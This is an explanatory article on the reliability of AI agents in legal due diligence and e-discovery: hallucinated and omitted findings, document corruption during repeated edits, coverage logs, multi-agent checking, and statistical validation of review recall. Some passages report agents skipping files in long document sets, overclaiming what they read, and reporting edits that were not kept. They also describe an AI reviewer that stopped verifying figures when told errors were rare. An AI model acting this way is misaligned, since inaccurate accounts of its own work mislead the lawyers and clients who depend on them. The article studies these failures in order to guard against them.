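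Muse Spark's memos would leave out less than half as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's, but they would contain 56 times as many misleading inventions. Which is worse depends on who checks the work. A junior lawyer can catch an invented termination date by looking up the clause, but finding an omitted termination right means going back to the contracts. A firm that checks every statement against its source could therefore reasonably prefer Muse Spark. A partner with an hour before a client call should prefer GPT-6.2 Astra, because almost everything in its memo will at least have a basis in the documents.

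Muse Spark's hallucinations may also vary widely in number from task to task, which its average doesn't show. If its 168 hallucinations fell at random across the 100 tasks, only about 19 tasks would have none. To score 8.9%, the model would need to meet every criterion in nearly half of those 19. No model on either leaderboard comes close to that rate, so some memos probably contain many hallucinations and others none. If so, finding no hallucinations in a few memos gives a reviewer little reason to trust the next one.

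A model can do well on both completeness and truthfulness. At its maximum effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra meets 93.8% of criteria with 0.06 material hallucinations per task, and Astra for Law meets 94.4% with 0.03. Both leave out somewhat more than Muse Spark but invent far less. The hallucination rates come from checking the work against the documents in the file, so they show less about invented court decisions, which a grader could not confirm or refute from those documents.

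### The defects a lawyer will meet

Agents are especially likely to miss issues when the collection is large. Harvey's separate diligence tasks contain up to 80 million tokens of documents each, and no standard model or coding agent that Harvey tried met more than 43.8% of the criteria. GLM-5.2 reached 46.1% in a harness that let it divide the reading among subagents, and 60.1% after training that largely taught it to delegate more. Similarly, two strong models in Pereyra and Grupen's simulated law firm mostly reasoned correctly about what they found but met only about half the criteria. Their all-pass rate fell to zero on tasks that required long lists of matters or files. The scores above 90% on the main benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would review a full data room.

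An agent can also read a document and miss an issue because the important words look innocent. Freshfields' *The AI Blind Spot* (2026), a law firm's account of AI in disputes, describes an indictment in which prosecutors cited "surgery" and "flights" as coded references to the dates of secret deals. Most readers would think an email about somebody's surgery was private and irrelevant. Freshfields argues that a human investigator would be more likely to admit not knowing what the words meant and ask.

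Other defects appear only when a reader considers two clauses together. In an invented example, one clause lets a customer end its contract if Crestview changes hands, and another lets a bank demand repayment of a loan if Crestview loses that customer. A memo that lists the clauses separately can describe each correctly and still fail to warn the board that the purchase could trigger both. Hübers and colleagues' unsolved problem of matching amendments to their contracts is a simpler version of this problem.

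An agent may find an issue but give it the wrong weight. Freshfields warns that a model could discount an incriminating email because its author later claimed not to have meant it, or overstate a finding that the evidence supports only with qualifications. It also cites a January 2026 study by Rory Pulvino and colleagues, who asked a model whether a prosecutor should file charges. The model kept recommending charges after the researchers added serious flaws to the case. It became more hesitant only when they combined a severe flaw with a detailed account favourable to the defence. Similarly, a due diligence agent could rate a clause "high" on first reading and keep that rating after finding a waiver.

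An unsupported citation is easy to overlook because each part of it looks sound. Alexander describes answers that state the law correctly and cite a real case, but the cited passage does not support the statement. A lawyer who only confirms that the case exists will miss the error. *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, an earlier study of AI research tools, including two from Thomson Reuters, found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. With an agent, the error may begin many steps before the citation. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) labelled where hallucinations started in 3,414 examples of legal agents' work, and describes errors in tool use and reasoning that led to invented holdings and miscited authorities. In a contract review, an agent that opens the wrong version of an agreement may quote it accurately throughout the memo, so that every citation leads to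 a real clause that no longer applies.

Finally, an agent may get the content right but damage the file. A Word document is a compressed package of smaller files, and some agents unpack it, edit the code inside and repack it. *WordInferBench* (2026) describes cases where this broke references between the parts, so that Word could reject the document or silently drop the changes. *DocOps* (2026) describes agents that made plausible local edits while damaging formulas, bookmarks or heading levels elsewhere. A deal team may not notice a broken formula in an exposure table until somebody changes a contract value and the total stays the same.

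### What repeated editing does to a document

Damage of this kind matters most in a redline, a copy of a contract that shows proposed insertions and deletions. The agent edits the contract's text, so it can introduce errors into clauses that nobody asked it to change. For most other deliverables, it writes something new and leaves the original alone.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much content survives a long series of edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 professional fields and pairs each editing instruction with one that reverses it. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files back in date order in a new session. A perfect editor would return the original ledger, so the researchers could measure damage without writing a correct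 answer for every task.

They repeated this with different edits for ten round trips, or 20 edits. After each round trip, a program written for that type of document compared the result with the original. The program for recipes heavily penalises a change from 200 to 800 grams of butter, but ignores a change from 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms. The scores for the three best of the 19 models were:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a severe loss |
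|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |

These three models lost a quarter of the content on average, and all 19 lost an average of half. Drops of at least ten points in a single round trip caused about 80% of the damage. Between these drops, the models often returned the document almost intact. So a lawyer who finds three of an agent's edits perfect can't assume that the fourth is safe.

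Weaker models mostly damaged documents by deleting content, while the best models mostly altered it. A deleted clause leaves a gap in the numbering, but a contract still looks complete if its liability cap changes from $200,000 to $800,000.

Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% on documents of about 10,000, and many commercial contracts are longer than that. Irrelevant files in the context also lowered scores. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

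Giving the models tools for reading files, writing them and running code did not help. GPT-5.4's final score fell to 68.3%. In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper, the commenter simonw objected that an agent that reads a whole file and writes it out again still passes all the text through the model, which is known to cause errors. The objection is partly right, because GPT-5.4 made about half of its edits by writing out files, though it made 45% by running code. The experiment doesn't show how well an agent would do if its tools could change only one clause at a time.

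Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification from the research team, calls the benchmark a stress test and points out that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools, but it gives no measurements for such systems. Still, a quarter is certainly too high an estimate for one ordinary redline, which involves fewer edits and rarely requires the agent to restructure the whole document. Splitting, merging and sorting content were among the hardest operations in the study, while local changes to wording were easier. The figure is more relevant to a contract that goes through many rounds of negotiation, where an agent produces each draft from the last.

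Newer models probably do better. GPT-4o retained 14.7% after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, retained 71.5%. But the published DELEGATE-52 scores only cover models up to early 2026, and *WordInferBench*, from November, still describes agents that corrupt files. Redline Bench, from the company Crosby, is closer to the legal task. Models exchange markups over several turns of a negotiation and are graded on rubrics written by attorneys. Harvey reports that Tenet did substantially better on this test than the model it was built from, although Tenet wasn't trained on it. A rubric of desired changes can still miss an unwanted change in a clause it doesn't mention.

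For redlining, it is safest to have the agent replace specific passages and leave the rest of the file alone. Whatever method the agent used, the lawyer can use ordinary comparison software to check the finished draft against the last version the other side sent. The comparison should show only the requested changes. It will reveal an altered liability cap even if the agent made the change with tracking switched off, and it will show when Word has dropped an edit that the agent reported making.

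## Preventing failures while the review is running

Mistakes are easiest to fix when a team finds them early. A lawyer who finds a badly worded rule in the first fifty documents can rewrite one sentence, rather than finding it at the end and perhaps having to run the whole review again.

### Piloting the prompt

Lawyers can catch misunderstandings of the review standard before the full run by piloting the prompt on a small set of coded documents, as the lawyers in the subpoena study did. In *Case Study*, Emory (2025) describes a pilot of Relativity's generative tool on 7,100 documents that other parties had produced in discovery. Reviewers had tagged all of them with one broad issue, and the senior lawyers urgently needed to sort them into nine narrower, interrelated issues.

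The senior lawyers chose 10 to 15 key examples of each narrow issue, coded every example for all nine issues and split them in half. They developed the prompts on one half. In each round, they read the documents the tool had misclassified and explained what was wrong, and the team reworded the prompts. By the fourth round, the tool made no mistakes on two of the issues. On two others, the latest wording brought in a few more irrelevant documents without finding any more relevant ones, so there was little to gain from another round.

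The team kept the other half of the examples to test for overfitting, which happens when a prompt describes the documents used to refine it instead of the issue. Suppose that in one of those documents in the dismissal case, someone asks when the employee will return a laptop, and the lawyer adds a rule about laptops. The score on that set goes up, but the rule may bring in hundreds of irrelevant emails to the IT department. Emory's prompts did somewhat worse on the unused half, as the team expected, but still well enough. The team then coded random documents until it had 20 that belonged to at least one issue. The results on these varied by issue, but 20 documents are too few to measure accuracy on any one issue.

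The pilot also revealed errors that better wording would not fix. The tool kept marking the wrong documents for one issue that depended on particular dates and parties, so the team planned to combine the tool's scores with filters and keyword searches. For two especially important issues, the team decided to include the borderline documents.

In the full run, the tool produced usable analyses of 6,622 documents and found none of the nine issues in 4,618 of them. The team checked a sample of those 4,618, and 9% of the sample was relevant, though not important. If the sample is typical, the tool missed about 415 relevant documents. The lawyers could accept that because they were organising another party's documents for their own use, but that many misses might be too many for a production. The tool produced no usable analysis for another 478 documents, so somebody has to review those too.

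When an agent chooses which files to open, a pilot tests its judgment but can't show whether it will read every file in the full review. Agents tend to skip files in long, tedious sets, so one that reads all eight contracts in a pilot may still leave many unread in a folder of 300. The team needs to check separately, during the real run, that the agent has read every file. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on AI in court filings, adds that private pilots usually leave no lasting record and that their results go out of date as models change. The team should therefore save the prompt, the model version and the coded documents, and repeat the test when the vendor updates the model.

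### A log of what the agent read

A program can build a coverage log from the harness's record of the text it returned to the agent, so the log doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it read. The log below is an invented example.

| File | Pages read | Finding | Source passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate supply contract | 34 of 34 | Customer may end the contract after a change of control | Clause 17.3, page 28 |
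| Northgate amendment no. 2 | 0 of 3 | None reported | |
| Warehouse lease | 6 of 41 | None reported | |
| Bank loan agreement | 88 of 88 | Bank may demand repayment after a change of control | Clause 22.1, page 61 |
| Scanned licence | 0 of 12 | No readable text | |

Software fills in the first two columns, starting from the data room's list of files, so a file that the agent never opened still gets a row. The agent supplies the findings and passages, and the software can check that each quotation appears on the cited page, which catches invented quotations but not misreadings of real ones.

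The log shows that the agent saw only 6 of the lease's 41 pages, so "none reported" is very weak evidence that there was nothing to find. The unread amendment is more urgent because it may have deleted the termination right listed in the row above.

Smyth and colleagues faced several practical problems in building their log for OverclaimBench. A command to open a file doesn't prove that any text came back, so the logging program has to check the output. Some harnesses store subagents' work separately, and a log that omits it will list files as unread when a subagent has read them. Their rule of counting only lines that appear in just one file would work badly for fifty contracts drawn up from one template, so a legal tool should label each passage with its file and page when it returns the text to the agent.

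The harness could also use the log during the run to stop the agent from finishing while pages remain unread, or to send those pages to subagents, which improves coverage but not the honesty of the final report. Smyth and colleagues used their log only to measure agents, so nobody knows yet how much this would help. Using the log this way would not catch defects that an agent overlooks in pages it has read.

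### Tracing a finding to its evidence

The log shows that the agent read page 28, but not how it concluded from that page that the customer could leave. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a program that connects the claims in an agent's final report to the work behind them. The program runs alongside the agent and copies the record of the session, including messages, commands, results and files. It combines related records into units, such as a command and its output, and groups those units into phases, such as inspecting files or checking results. It then joins the pieces with labelled links. A "uses" link connects a step to a file it drew on, a "checked by" link connects a result to its test, and a "supports" link connects evidence to a claim.

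Suppose a memo says that the sale does not require the landlord's consent. A reviewer could follow the "supports" link from that sentence to a clause in the lease, then open the step in which the agent read the clause. If no step shows the agent comparing the clause with later amendments, the reviewer knows to open the amendments next.

Only the copied record is fact. A model decides how to group the record and which links to draw, and Kim and colleagues warn that these choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A mistaken "supports" link could make an unfounded statement look proved, so the reviewer still has to read the passage.

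The evidence for the method is two demonstrations. In one, a coding agent added a function to a software library and reported a passing test run at the end. The trace showed that it had tested the main behaviour first and a special case later, with a separate test, so a reviewer could see what each test had covered. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers catch more errors or work faster with the graph.

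### Dividing the questions among several agents

Teams often give each agent a narrower job, hoping it will miss less. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, tested this in October on a financial task that resembles checking contracts against a client's terms. A program wrote 300 credit memos of about 1,100 words, each of which had to satisfy six requirements, such as using the income stated in the employment section for every calculation. Of the resulting 1,800 checks, 664 had defects planted by the program and 1,136 were clean.

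Liu compared a single agent that checked all six requirements at once with three agents that each checked two. All the agents used the same model and wording, and the three did not communicate with each other. Liu also ran the single agent three times and counted a defect as caught if any run flagged it. Each cell below gives the share of defects caught, then the share of clean checks that raised a false alarm.

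| Model | One agent | Team of three | One agent run three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3% / 16.0% | 73.3% / 25.4% | 85.4% / 35.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.2% / 4.7% | 83.4% / 7.6% | 95.6% / 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.5% / 1.3% | 87.7% / 2.5% | 92.9% / 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4% / 0.0% | 99.1% / 1.3% | 100% / 0.1% |

The team caught more defects with three of the four models, but it raised more false alarms with all four and used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens. The extra defects caught and the extra false alarms nearly cancelled out when accuracy on defective checks was averaged with accuracy on clean checks. Sonnet 5.5 already caught almost every defect without the team, which left little room for improvement. Its team found two fewer defects and raised 15 more false alarms.

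Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare defects are. In a review of 1,000 checks, 2% of them defective, a team with Haiku's rates would find about one more of the 20 defects and raise about 12 more false alarms. That is worthwhile for a clause that could stop a deal, but false alarms also draw attention away from real problems. Foley & Lardner's *What Cross-Border M&A Teaches About the Limits of Legal AI* describes loosely scoped reviews that return 500 findings, of which perhaps 50 matter to the transaction, and warns that the finding that decides the deal may get no more attention than the boilerplate around it.

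Many of Sonnet's false alarms came from the agent checking stated income, which kept flagging a sentence that added a housing allowance to that income, although another agent was responsible for that issue. When Liu showed each agent the requirements that the others were checking, Sonnet's false alarms fell from 1.3% to 0.3% and Haiku's from 2.5% to 1.3%. The smaller Qwen model did not improve. A lawyer who splits a contract review among agents should therefore tell the agent checking liability caps that another is checking indemnities. Liu also found that most of Haiku's false alarms quoted a sentence that was defective under another requirement, so the team's true false-alarm rate is probably lower than the table suggests.

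The memos are short and artificial, and every defect is an inconsistency that a program can verify. Liu did not test omissions or matters of judgment, which cause much of the trouble in legal work. The agents also had to decide each requirement once, in no more than three sentences. Without that instruction, the team raised even more extra false alarms with every model. The results don't apply to a data room too large for one agent's context, where dividing the files also lets the agents read more of them.

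### What a second agent adds

A second agent helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to make mistakes on the same passages. In Liu's figures for Haiku, a single run missed 17.5% of defects, and all three runs missed the same 7.1%. If each run's misses were independent, all three would have missed only about 0.5% (0.175³). Running the agent again still helped, but much less than independent reviewers would have.

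With Sonnet, the three runs disagreed on fewer than 1% of the checks, and nearly all of their answers were right. On a harder document, two copies of the same model might agree just as often on a wrong reading, and the lawyer could learn little from their agreement. A document may also contain text that misleads an agent, and a second agent reading it can make the same mistake. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a study of AI evaluation in medicine, notes that models used as judges may also favour their own output.

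Using a different company's model and hiding the first agent's answer can make the second review more independent. The second agent can also do a different job from the first. Liu describes a study in which another team of agents compared research papers with their code. Without a filter, the team found 75% of the discrepancies, up from 59% for one agent, but precision fell from 92% to 74%. Adding a stage to filter the findings restored the precision.

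A checker can create a lot of extra work by raising false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. Working as an agent, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors and took 15.3 steps per excerpt. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 55.0%. That implies a precision of about 41%, so roughly three of every five warnings were wrong. GPT-5 is no longer close to the leading models, but all five models in the study had trouble with subtle errors.

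### What people catch

The best evidence on people checking legal AI comes from a trial with 66 law students, reported by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. They built an assistant for Los Angeles debt cases in which the defendant never responded. The court must still confirm that the creditor has met a series of legal requirements, and the files average about 55 pages. For each requirement, the assistant retrieves likely pages and copies out quotations. Software discards any quotation it cannot find in the original. The model then writes a recommendation based on the remaining quotations and cites them.

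The students had 80 minutes of training, and each reviewed 12 cases with or without the assistant. Those with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and spent about 37 seconds on each requirement, compared with 49 for those without it. The table covers the five requirements that some cases failed.

| Requirement | Defects | Accuracy, unaided and aided | Defects found, unaided and aided |
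|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 32 | 78%, 88% | 91%, 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85%, 92% | 68%, 63% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 90%, 91% | 61%, 94% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86%, 95% | 79%, 86% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 88%, 93% | 50%, 50% |

Accuracy improved partly because aided students rejected fewer valid cases. They did not always find more defects than unaided students. They still missed 7 of the 19 address defects and 3 of the 6 ownership problems, though the numbers are too small to conclude much from about any one requirement. Aided students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly.

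The time savings were largest where students had to search many pages for one fact, since checking a quotation is faster than finding it. This is relevant to the dispute over whether checking cancels out the time that AI saves, which Williams and others call the verification-value paradox. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* rejects the idea, partly because checking has always been the lawyer's job. A commenter there replies that checking invented output is a new burden. The trial suggests that the net saving depends on the task. A memo with clause references is also much quicker to check than one without.

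Experience only partly protects reviewers against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were always correct. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Similarly, a partner who checks ten good findings could become less careful with the ones that follow. LSJ's *The sirens song of GenAI* describes law students who had been trained to use AI responsibly but still failed to verify its output, perhaps because they grew more confident as they worked with it.

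Reviewers may stop checking if they underestimate the error rate. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model acted as the reviewer and could look up the figures in a draft. When the model was told that 3% of drafts contained errors, although the real rate was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When it was told the real rate, it looked something up in every review and let no wrong figures through. People may react differently, but a supervisor could easily mislead reviewers in the same way by calling a tool "very accurate". It would be better to give them the error rate from the pilot.

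General warnings are less effective than specific instructions about what to check. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports an experiment in which a warning about AI summaries made people check the summaries more often, while a warning about mathematics had no significant effect. Some participants said that the time limit had kept them from checking. Williams describes a law firm whose written policy required independent verification but did not specify how much checking the task needed, and one of its lawyers filed hallucinated material anyway. An instruction such as "Open every cited clause, and read every contract that the memo calls low risk" gives the reviewer a definite task, and the supervisor can allow time for it.

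### Whether citations help

Every aided student in the debt trial saw citations, so the trial can't separate the effect of the citations from that of the recommendations. Other studies give more direct evidence. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (2025), Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave law students either AI summaries of legal complaints or the complaints with AI highlighting. According to Worledge and colleagues, highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, and summaries improved neither. Highlighting lets the reader see the surrounding text in the source. In an eight-person study in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), participants who had no source passages or unhelpful ones often resorted to keyword searches.

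Showing reviewers the evidence doesn't guarantee that they will use it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers a display that matched each claim in an AI answer with evidence from scientific papers and marked unsupported claims. The researchers trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary citations, but they did not make more changes to its text. The display was cluttered and time was short. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) let readers open the evidence in small steps without leaving the answer. Compared with readers using a chat tool, these readers wrote substantially better revisions of AI-generated claims with about the same effort. These results suggest that, in a legal memo, a link that opens the contract at the right clause would work better than a separate table of sources.

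The reviewer also has to check whether the passage proves the statement. Confirming that a cited case exists is not enough, and *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) suggests that accepting the model's explanation of why the case is relevant may not be enough either. In a contract review, the agent might quote a termination clause correctly but overlook that it applies only after the first five years.

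### Looking for what is missing

Checking every statement in a memo does not show whether the memo is complete. If it lists three contracts that need consent, the reviewer can open and confirm all three, but nothing in the memo would show that the agent missed a fourth. Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot reveal an omission and that only redoing the work can. This is true when the reviewer has only the memo, but a coverage log at least lets the reviewer reread only the files that the agent skipped or reported nothing about.

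AI checkers have the same weakness, but breaking the question into parts helps. Fox, Markham and colleagues studied AI-written notes of medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). Their method extracts from the conversation the facts that a note should contain, then asks the checker about each one separately. The checker caught more omissions this way, mostly because it had to give a definite answer on every fact and the method applied a fixed rule to those answers. The list of facts itself contributed less. The method still failed when a note left a fact out of one place but mentioned it elsewhere.

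For a deal, one agent could list every consent requirement, notice period and termination right in the contracts without seeing the memo. A checker would then check whether the memo reports each item. This only finds listed items that the memo omits, so it misses any clause that the first agent overlooked. A lawyer can catch some of these clauses by writing down what the files ought to contain before reading the memo. For example, large bank loans usually have a change-of-control clause, so if the log shows "none reported" for such a loan, the lawyer should open the loan agreement.

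## Testing a finished review by sampling

When a review has sorted documents into responsive and not responsive, the team can estimate how many responsive ones it missed by having people check a random sample, a test lawyers call validation. Opening the loan agreement may turn up one missed clause, but it doesn't show how many others remain. The reviewers' own sense of how thorough they were is also a poor substitute for sampling. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) cites an experiment in which most searchers thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, when the average found was 7%.

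### Setting the criteria first

A team that picks its target after seeing the result can nearly always pick one the review meets. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, therefore advise writing a validation plan before the review begins. The plan, which can fit on one page in a simple case, records the team's target recall and precision, the uncertainty the team will accept, an early estimate of richness, how the team will draw the sample, who will code it and what result will trigger more work.

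They reject a universal pass mark such as 75% or 80% recall, because a routine dismissal claim may not justify the effort that a major patent suit does. A review can also reach 95% recall with only 10% precision, which means it marks nine unwanted documents for every responsive one. They also warn against promising the other side a particular target before anyone knows the documents well, unless the promise includes a way to change it. That makes sense, but the plan should keep the original target next to any new one, with the reason for the change.

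The plan also has to specify whether the target applies to the estimate or to the lower end of its range. In the example below, the team wants an estimated recall of at least 80%, with the lower end of the range above 75%.

### Coding the sample blind

The sample should come from everything in scope, including files that the agent never opened or could not read and any that a keyword search removed before the agent started. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), Grossman and Cormack work through a review in which keywords keep 70% of the responsive documents, software finds 80% of those, and human reviewers accept 75% of what the software finds. Multiplying the three gives an overall recall of 42%. A team that sampled only the documents left after the keyword search would measure recall at 60%.

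A lawyer who knows the case then codes each sampled document without seeing the agent's label or its reasons. A lawyer who knows that the agent rejected an email has a reason to reject it too. Grossman and Cormack compare unblinded coding to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from questioners who knew the answer.

Blinding does not help much if the lawyer shares the review's mistakes. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, argue that a recall estimate is meaningful only if the judgments behind it are independent of the review. In lawsuits, parties often use the same decisions to train the software, to decide when to stop the review and to validate it. Suppose the reviewers in the dismissal case wrongly think that emails with questions about severance pay are irrelevant. The software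 learns to discard those emails, and the same reviewers find nothing wrong when they check the discards.

Hiding the labels also fails if the whole sample comes from the discards, because the lawyer can guess what the agent decided. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues describe this problem in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, which covers a lawsuit over a failed Irish insurer. Barristers checking discarded documents had an incentive to mark few of them relevant, since each one they marked relevant lowered the review's recall. On one ambiguous request, they could justify rejecting almost everything, and estimated recall was 98%. When other barristers checked the same request, it was 100%. Mixing accepted and discarded documents in the sample removes the most obvious cue to the agent's decisions.

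### From fifteen documents to a recall estimate

Suppose a review marks 10,000 documents as responsive, 7,000 of them correctly, and discards another 100,000. A lawyer codes a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents, mixed with some accepted ones, and finds that 15 of the 1,500 discards are responsive.

elusion = 15 ÷ 1,500 = 1%

documents missed ≈ 1% × 100,000 = 1,000

recall ≈ 7,000 ÷ (7,000 + 1,000) = 87.5%

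Another 1,500 documents might have contained 11 responsive ones, or 20. To find the range, the team works out which true rates could plausibly have produced 15. If 1.64% of the discards were responsive, a sample this size would contain about 25 on average, and only one sample in forty would contain 15 or fewer. If 0.56% were responsive, it would contain about eight on average, and only one in forty would contain 15 or more. These two rates are the ends of the 95% interval. (A method that produces 95% intervals captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples.)

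| Responsive share of the discards | Documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56% | 560 | 92.6% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 87.5% |
| 1.64% | 1,640 | 81.0% |

Recall is therefore somewhere between roughly 81% and 93%, and the review meets both of the team's criteria.

The calculation treats the 7,000 as exact, but a real team would estimate that number from a sample too. If it coded 500 of the 10,000 accepted documents and found 350 responsive, the true total could be from about 6,600 to 7,400. With 1,000 documents missed, recall would still be between 87% and 88%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 15 responsive documents found in the discard sample, so extra checking should go there. It takes a lot of extra review, though, as the team would have to code four times as many discards, and find 60 responsive ones, to narrow the range to between 84% and 90%.

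Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second pass after the blind coding, in which the lawyer rechecks every disagreement with the review and logs any decision they change. This catches slips, but it can only raise the review's score, because every change sides with the review. If the lawyer decided that five of the 15 documents were not responsive after all, estimated recall would rise from 87.5% to 91%. The team should report the blind result as well.

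### Low elusion and poor recall

A much worse review can produce the same sample result. In the right-hand column below, responsive documents are rarer and the review found only 700 of them, but the lawyer still finds 15 in a sample of 1,500 discarded documents.

| | Richness 7.3% | Richness 1.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Correctly marked | 7,000 | 700 |
| Discarded | 100,000 | 100,000 |
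| Elusion | 1% | 1% |
| Estimated recall | 87.5% | 41% |
| 95% interval for recall | 81% to 93% | 30% to 56% |

Both reviews missed about 1,000 relevant documents. That is a small loss for the review that found 7,000, but a serious failure for the one that found 700, because it missed more than half of the relevant documents.

Low richness also makes recall harder to measure. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of 500,000 documents with an estimated richness of 2%, or about 10,000 responsive documents. The review discards 491,500, and a sample of 1,500 discards contains ten responsive ones. Elusion is therefore 0.67% and estimated recall is 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. That interval treats the total of 10,000 as exact, although it came from an earlier sample. If the team instead treated the number of responsive documents found, about 6,700, as exact, the interval would run from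 53% to 80%. A validation report should state which number it treats as exact.

Ahmadia and colleagues point out that measuring recall to within five percentage points takes a sample of 385 responsive documents. Many lawyers believe that any 385 documents are enough. If 7.3% of the collection is responsive, a team would have to code about 5,300 random documents to find 385 responsive ones, and at 1.7% about 23,000. The 385 figure assumes the worst case, a recall near 50%. If recall is near 87.5%, about 170 responsive documents are enough. Grossman and Cormack conclude that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents can expose a major failure but can't guarantee success.

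A sample can contain no responsive documents even when the review has missed many. The Rule of Three estimates the upper limit on the share of responsive documents as three divided by the sample size. If a lawyer codes 300 discards and finds none responsive, the team can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the discards are responsive. In the low-richness review above, that would still allow for 1,000 missed documents and a recall of 41%.

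### Mistakes outside the discards

As the opioid review showed, a sample of unread documents can't reveal a responsive document that a person read and wrongly rejected. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, who has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in large cases, uses a hypothetical review of five million documents to show how much this could matter.

| | Read and accepted | Read and rejected | Never read |
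|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Documents sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Responsive in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated responsive in the group | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

If the team samples only the unread documents and trusts the reviewers about the rest, it estimates recall at 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. If it samples all three groups, it gets 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. Forrest's reviewers are remarkably bad, since 40% of the documents they rejected were responsive. In the opioid review the share was only about 4%, judging by the expert's sample, but that was enough to make the team's own check badly wrong.

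Sampling each group separately is called stratified sampling. The team has to multiply each group's rate by the group's size before adding the results, because otherwise a small group would count as much as a large one. Ahmadia and colleagues think one random sample of the whole collection, which includes the rejected documents, is enough for most cases. Stratifying is worth the extra work when the team suspects that one group is worse than the rest. With an AI agent, the obvious groups are documents the agent rejected, documents the agent accepted but a person then rejected, and files the agent never read.

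The Irish lawsuit shows how far the two kinds of test can diverge. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) reports on barristers who searched 169,000 documents with a commercial tool. An independent reviewer then coded a stratified sample blind. The sample had ten groups of 400 documents, divided by which software had found them and how the barristers had coded them, plus 1,600 documents that no software had found. The barristers also checked samples drawn only from the unread documents, as the vendor recommended, and so did a different pair of barristers. The same five researchers also published results from these tests as Harbison and colleagues, but some of the recall estimates from the blind sample are higher in that version.

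| Request | Blind stratified sample, O'Halloran | Blind stratified sample, Harbison | Unread documents only, original reviewers | Unread documents only, other reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 59% | 91% | 40% |

O'Halloran and colleagues emphasise the five odd-numbered requests, on which the original reviewers' check overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. With the companion paper's figures, the overstatement ranges from 1 to 32 points. On request 4, the check understated recall by 14 points. Checking only the unread documents was clearly unreliable and usually overstated recall, but the size of the bias is uncertain. Two of the five researchers, Grossman and Cormack, had developed the software that was compared with the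 commercial tool in this test.

Using other reviewers did not solve the problem. Their estimates were higher than the original reviewers' on three requests, lower on two and the same on one. They may have been more independent, but they still examined only unread documents.

### Stopping or continuing

Before accepting a good score, someone should read the missed documents. If nine of the 15 came from one manager's mailbox, or if most concern severance pay, the review has a gap that the team can fix. If they have nothing in common, there may be no easy fix. Ahmadia and colleagues treat this reading as a check on the metrics, and consider a pattern in the missed documents a problem even when the metrics look acceptable.

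When a review fails, the team can rewrite the prompt, have people read the borderline documents or accept more of the documents the software ranked lower. The team then has to validate the review again on fresh documents, because a rewritten prompt may work only for the 15 documents the review missed.

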